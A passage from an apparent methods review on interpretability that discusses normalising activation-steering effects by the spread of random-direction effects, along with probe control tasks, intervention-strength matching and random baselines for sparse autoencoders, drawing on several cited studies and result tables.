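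Dividing an effect by the spread of effects from random interventions cancels the logit scale, as dividing by the clean logit difference does. This unit doesn't require correct answers, as a fitted temperature does, or a corrupted prompt, as a recovery fraction does. But as with recovery fractions, a tiny denominator can inflate the score, so a model that barely reacts to random directions can score high even when the measured effect is small.

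### Control tasks and Cohen's d

Work on probes provides a well-known precedent for judging a result against a meaningless version of the same procedure. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. High accuracy may mean that the activations encode the property, or only that the probe learned the task by itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how well probes can memorize words. Their control task gives every distinct word a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorizing words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They applied the test to ELMo, a language model from 2018.

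| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | **26.0** |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | **4.5** |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | **31.4** |

The two probes on the first layer are almost equally accurate, but the neural network probe can memorize nearly all the random labels. The first layer has higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer.

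Selectivity depends on how researchers build the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives a word like "love" only one label, though it can be a noun or a verb in real text. The control therefore rewards only memorization and doesn't resemble language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, but another test in the same paper indicated the opposite.

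Researchers still use control tasks, but they now design them to test for a specific suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's reasoning will produce the right answer. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. One of the controls shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the true labels scored higher than those trained on the shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

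The new unit divides an effect by the spread of the control effects, whereas selectivity subtracts the control. Subtracting the average effect of random directions would change little, because they push the output up about as often as down. In all four of Kocielnik and colleagues' models, this average was close to zero, but the spread around it differed between models.

Cohen's d, the most common standardized effect size in psychology, also divides by a standard deviation. If a course raises test scores by 5 points and students' scores have a standard deviation of 10, d is 0.5. That standard deviation measures how much students' scores vary, whereas the control standard deviation measures how much the effects of random interventions vary. The usual labels for d therefore don't apply to effects measured in control standard deviations. A d of 0.8 counts as large, but many random directions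 have an effect of at least 0.8 control standard deviations.

### Nine steering methods in four models

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether steering changes a model's self-reported appetite for risk, its choices, or both. They gave Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-3 7B and Ministral-3 8B two games and two questionnaires. In one game, the model chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over when some of them lose. In the other, it chooses how many times to pump a balloon that may burst. The questionnaires are the Big Five Inventory, which covers broad personality traits, and DOSPERT, in which respondents rate how likely they are to do risky things such as gambling.

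They built steering vectors in nine ways and scored each by its swing, the difference in log-odds between adding the vector and subtracting it. They then divided each swing by the standard deviation of the swings from eight random directions in the same model on the same measure. The table groups the methods by what the vectors came from.

| Source of the vectors | Methods | Median effect on choices | Median effect on questionnaires |
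|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take risks in the game | 2 | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles that don't mention risk | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

An effect counted if it was more than 3.5 control standard deviations from the random average in the intended direction. Vectors from descriptions and personality profiles met this threshold in 31 of 40 cases on the questionnaires but in none of 40 on the games, so steering a model to describe itself as a gambler doesn't necessarily make it gamble.

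This conclusion doesn't depend on the unit. For vectors from the model's own choices, the effect on choices was 13.5 times the effect on questionnaires in log-odds and 24.8 times in control standard deviations. For vectors from the descriptions and profiles, the ratio was about 0.06 in log-odds and 0.05 to 0.11 in control standard deviations.

### Do random directions predict a model's responsiveness?

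Averaging raw swings across the models would have been misleading. On the card game, the standard deviation of the swings from the nine methods was 1.60 in Qwen and 0.16 in Ministral, so Qwen would have dominated any average. The control unit can correct this only if random directions also move Qwen more than Ministral.

Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by correlating the logarithms of the two spreads across models. They also compared the spread of steering effects in the most and least responsive models, before and after dividing by the random spread.

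| Measure | Correlation between random and steering spread | Largest spread ÷ smallest, in log-odds | Largest spread ÷ smallest, in control units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.99 | 9.8 | **1.9** |
| Balloon game | 0.93 | 7.1 | **2.9** |
| Big Five | 0.93 | 3.7 | **1.6** |
| DOSPERT | 0.20 | 4.2 | **5.7** |

Using this unit removed most of the difference between models on the first three measures but increased it on DOSPERT. Random directions moved Qwen's DOSPERT scores about three times as much as the other models', but steering vectors moved Llama's the most. Dividing by the random spread therefore lowered Qwen's scores without making the models more comparable. Kocielnik and colleagues have no confident explanation, and they regard DOSPERT effects averaged over models as the least reliable in the study. These include the largest questionnaire effect, the 33.4 in the earlier table.

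Each correlation rests on only four models. If random and steering spread were unrelated, four models would still give a correlation of at least 0.93 about 3.5% of the time. The three high correlations also aren't independent, because the same models tended to be responsive on all three measures. The DOSPERT correlation of 0.20 is just as uncertain, since it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.94 to 0.97. The evidence supports checking the correlation on each new measure before using the unit, and doing this well would take more than four models.

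### How many random directions are enough?

Eight directions give only a rough estimate of the random spread. The table shows 95% ranges, assuming that the random effects follow a normal distribution.

| Random directions | True spread, relative to the estimate | True size of an effect measured as 10 control units | Apparent ratio between two models with equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.66 to 2.03 | 4.9 to 15.1 | up to 2.2 |
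| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 6.8 to 13.2 | up to 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 8.6 to 11.4 | up to 1.2 |

With eight directions per model, error in the denominator could make the same effect come out as 10 in one model and 20 in another. This error alone could also explain the 1.9-fold difference that remained between models on the card game.

If researchers knew the random spread exactly, they could set the threshold at 2.58 standard deviations from the average, which would include 99% of random effects. Because they estimate the spread from only eight directions, they use the t-distribution, which gives a threshold of 3.5. The higher threshold reduces the risk of mistaking a random effect for one that exceeds chance, but it doesn't make the measured size of the effect more precise.

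The error matters less within one model, because all nine methods' scores have the same denominator on a given measure. An error in it changes every score by the same factor and leaves their order intact. Using more random directions would improve comparisons between models, and would require no training data and, in this study, only a few more runs of the model.

### Making the interventions equally strong

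A random direction is a fair control only if researchers change the activation by the same amount along it as along the direction being tested. Steering papers usually report strength as a coefficient that multiplies the vector, but the same coefficient can produce a large change in one model and a negligible one in another. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) therefore measures the length of the change relative to the length of the original activation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's length, because this length grows with model size.

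Kocielnik and colleagues instead scale each direction by the standard deviation of the model's activations along it, so a dose of 1 pushes the activations by one standard deviation. This makes doses easier to compare between models, but it can make a steering vector longer than its random controls. If activations vary three times as much along the steering vector as along a typical random direction, the push is three times as long. An effect of 10.5 control units might then be 3.5 at equal length, if effects grow in proportion to length.

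*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) found that directions of equal length don't guarantee equal edits either. The study tested whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on the cue that caused the answer, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option. One intervention replaced the part of an activation along a fitted "cue direction" with its value from a prompt where the expert chose a different option. The controls did the same along other directions of length 1.

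The size of such an edit depends on how much the activation differs between the two prompts along the chosen direction. Suppose the difference is (3, 0.25). Replacing the part along (1, 0) changes the activation by 3, while replacing the part along (0, 1) changes it by 0.25. The first edit is 12 times as large as the second, even though both directions have length 1.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the cue direction had a larger effect than both controls and passed the study's criterion for a specific effect. But edits along it were about 3 times as large as those along a direction fitted to scrambled labels, and about 12 times as large as those along a random direction. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes that the result can't separate the influence of the cue from that of the edit's size.

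An intervention's strength can also be measured by how much it disrupts unrelated outputs. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering vectors with random directions of the same length, with vectors fitted to shuffled labels, and with controls that changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The steering vectors shifted behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero. A result is more convincing when it holds under several definitions of equal strength.

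The random spread has to be measured at the same dose as the effect. When Kocielnik and colleagues raised the dose from 1 to 8, the random spread grew by a factor of 5 to 9 on the questionnaires and 2 to 7 on the games. Dividing a dose-8 effect on a questionnaire by the dose-1 spread would therefore exaggerate it at least fivefold. Saturation is still a problem when the doses match. The effect of the own-choice vectors on the games rose to 108 control units at a dose of 3, then fell to 82 at a dose of 8 as the models reached the maximum number of cards or pumps.

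### What a large effect in control units can hide

A vector can have a larger effect than random directions without representing what its name suggests. Eftekharizadeh found that erasing the cue direction in Llama 3.2 3B had a larger effect than erasing a random direction, although the random edits were almost twice as large. But erasing a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels, with edits about as large as the cue direction's, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on which option the cue named. A comparison with random directions alone would not have shown this, because they lack the structure that the fitting procedure picks up from the data.

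A vector may also encode the format of the answers. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about whether behaviour is taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). With these labels, steering raised the score of the target answer relative to its alternative by 4.63 more than random directions did. When they reassigned the letters so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the effect was 3.00 for the target's original letter and −0.33 for its meaning, so the vectors mostly controlled the letter. Results differed on other data, and for one set of moral judgments the effect was larger for the meaning.

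Scrambled labels and reassigned letters are therefore separate tests to use alongside random directions. They can't replace the spread of effects from random directions as a unit, because they measure how much of an effect comes from a particular shortcut rather than how responsive a model is.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Random baselines can also show how much of a benchmark score requires learning. The circuit studies discussed earlier compared circuits with random ones of equal size. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a list of directions. It compares autoencoders trained normally with others that were prevented from learning freely.

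The restricted autoencoders came close to the normal ones on most tests. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the normal ones, on whether a language model could describe what activates each direction. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding a single direction that identifies a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact about a subject while preserving others. Guessing would score 0.50 on the concept test, so the restricted autoencoders beat guessing by 0.19 and the normal ones by 0.22.

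However, the closest results mostly come from autoencoders that could still learn a good deal. Their directions started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. This limit still lets a direction reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target that was originally perpendicular to it. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, the study's main model, typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

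Autoencoders with completely fixed random directions explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for normally trained ones, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. On the concept test, though, they matched normal autoencoders in one setting, at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that this test picks the best of tens of thousands of directions, some of which will match a concept by chance. A score of 0.70 on it is therefore poor evidence of learned concepts, while variance explained does distinguish learned directions from fixed random ones.

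Variance explained is also a limited measure, because autoencoders with similar scores can recover very different shares of the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, while the fourth recovered 43%.

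These baselines supply a zero point but not a unit. They show what an autoencoder can score with little or no learning of its directions, but defining a unit would also require measuring the spread of scores across many random autoencoders. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on an A100 graphics processor, whereas a random steering direction requires no training.

### Differences that rescaling can't remove

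Some steering methods work in one model and fail in another, which no choice of unit can fix. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods compress examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a vector that is meant to let the model do the task without seeing any examples. The table shows how often the vectors recovered a given share of the accuracy that the same model reached with five examples in its prompt.

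| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% of model–task pairs | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in architectural features such as vocabulary size and the number of layers and heads, but found no clear pattern. The third method, DoLa, amplifies the changes between a model's earlier and final layers to make its answers more factual. It helped the original Llama model but made little difference to most others, and it lowered some scores for Qwen 2.

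Part of the variation comes from the settings. The share of pairs that recovered 90% rose from 20% to 52% after a search over the strength of the function vectors and the number of attention heads used to build them. A comparison at one default strength therefore partly measures how well that strength suits each model. But the search took the best result from many combinations on only 50 test examples, so some of the improvement may be luck.

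Other studies found similar inconsistency. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared interventions by the relative size of the change to the activations, because steering coefficients aren't comparable between methods. Success still varied between concepts and between the four models tested. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) compared effects only within each model, because it found that the usable range of strengths varied so much between models.

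Effects can instead be measured as a share of an achievable effect. Da Silva and colleagues use each model's accuracy with five examples as the achievable level, while *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses the effect of patching in activations from a correct prompt at every remaining layer. The choice of unit can greatly change how large a vector's effect appears. If steering adds 0.4 to the log-odds, the effects of random directions have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the full patch adds 4, then the steering effect is 20 control standard deviations but 10% of the patch's effect.
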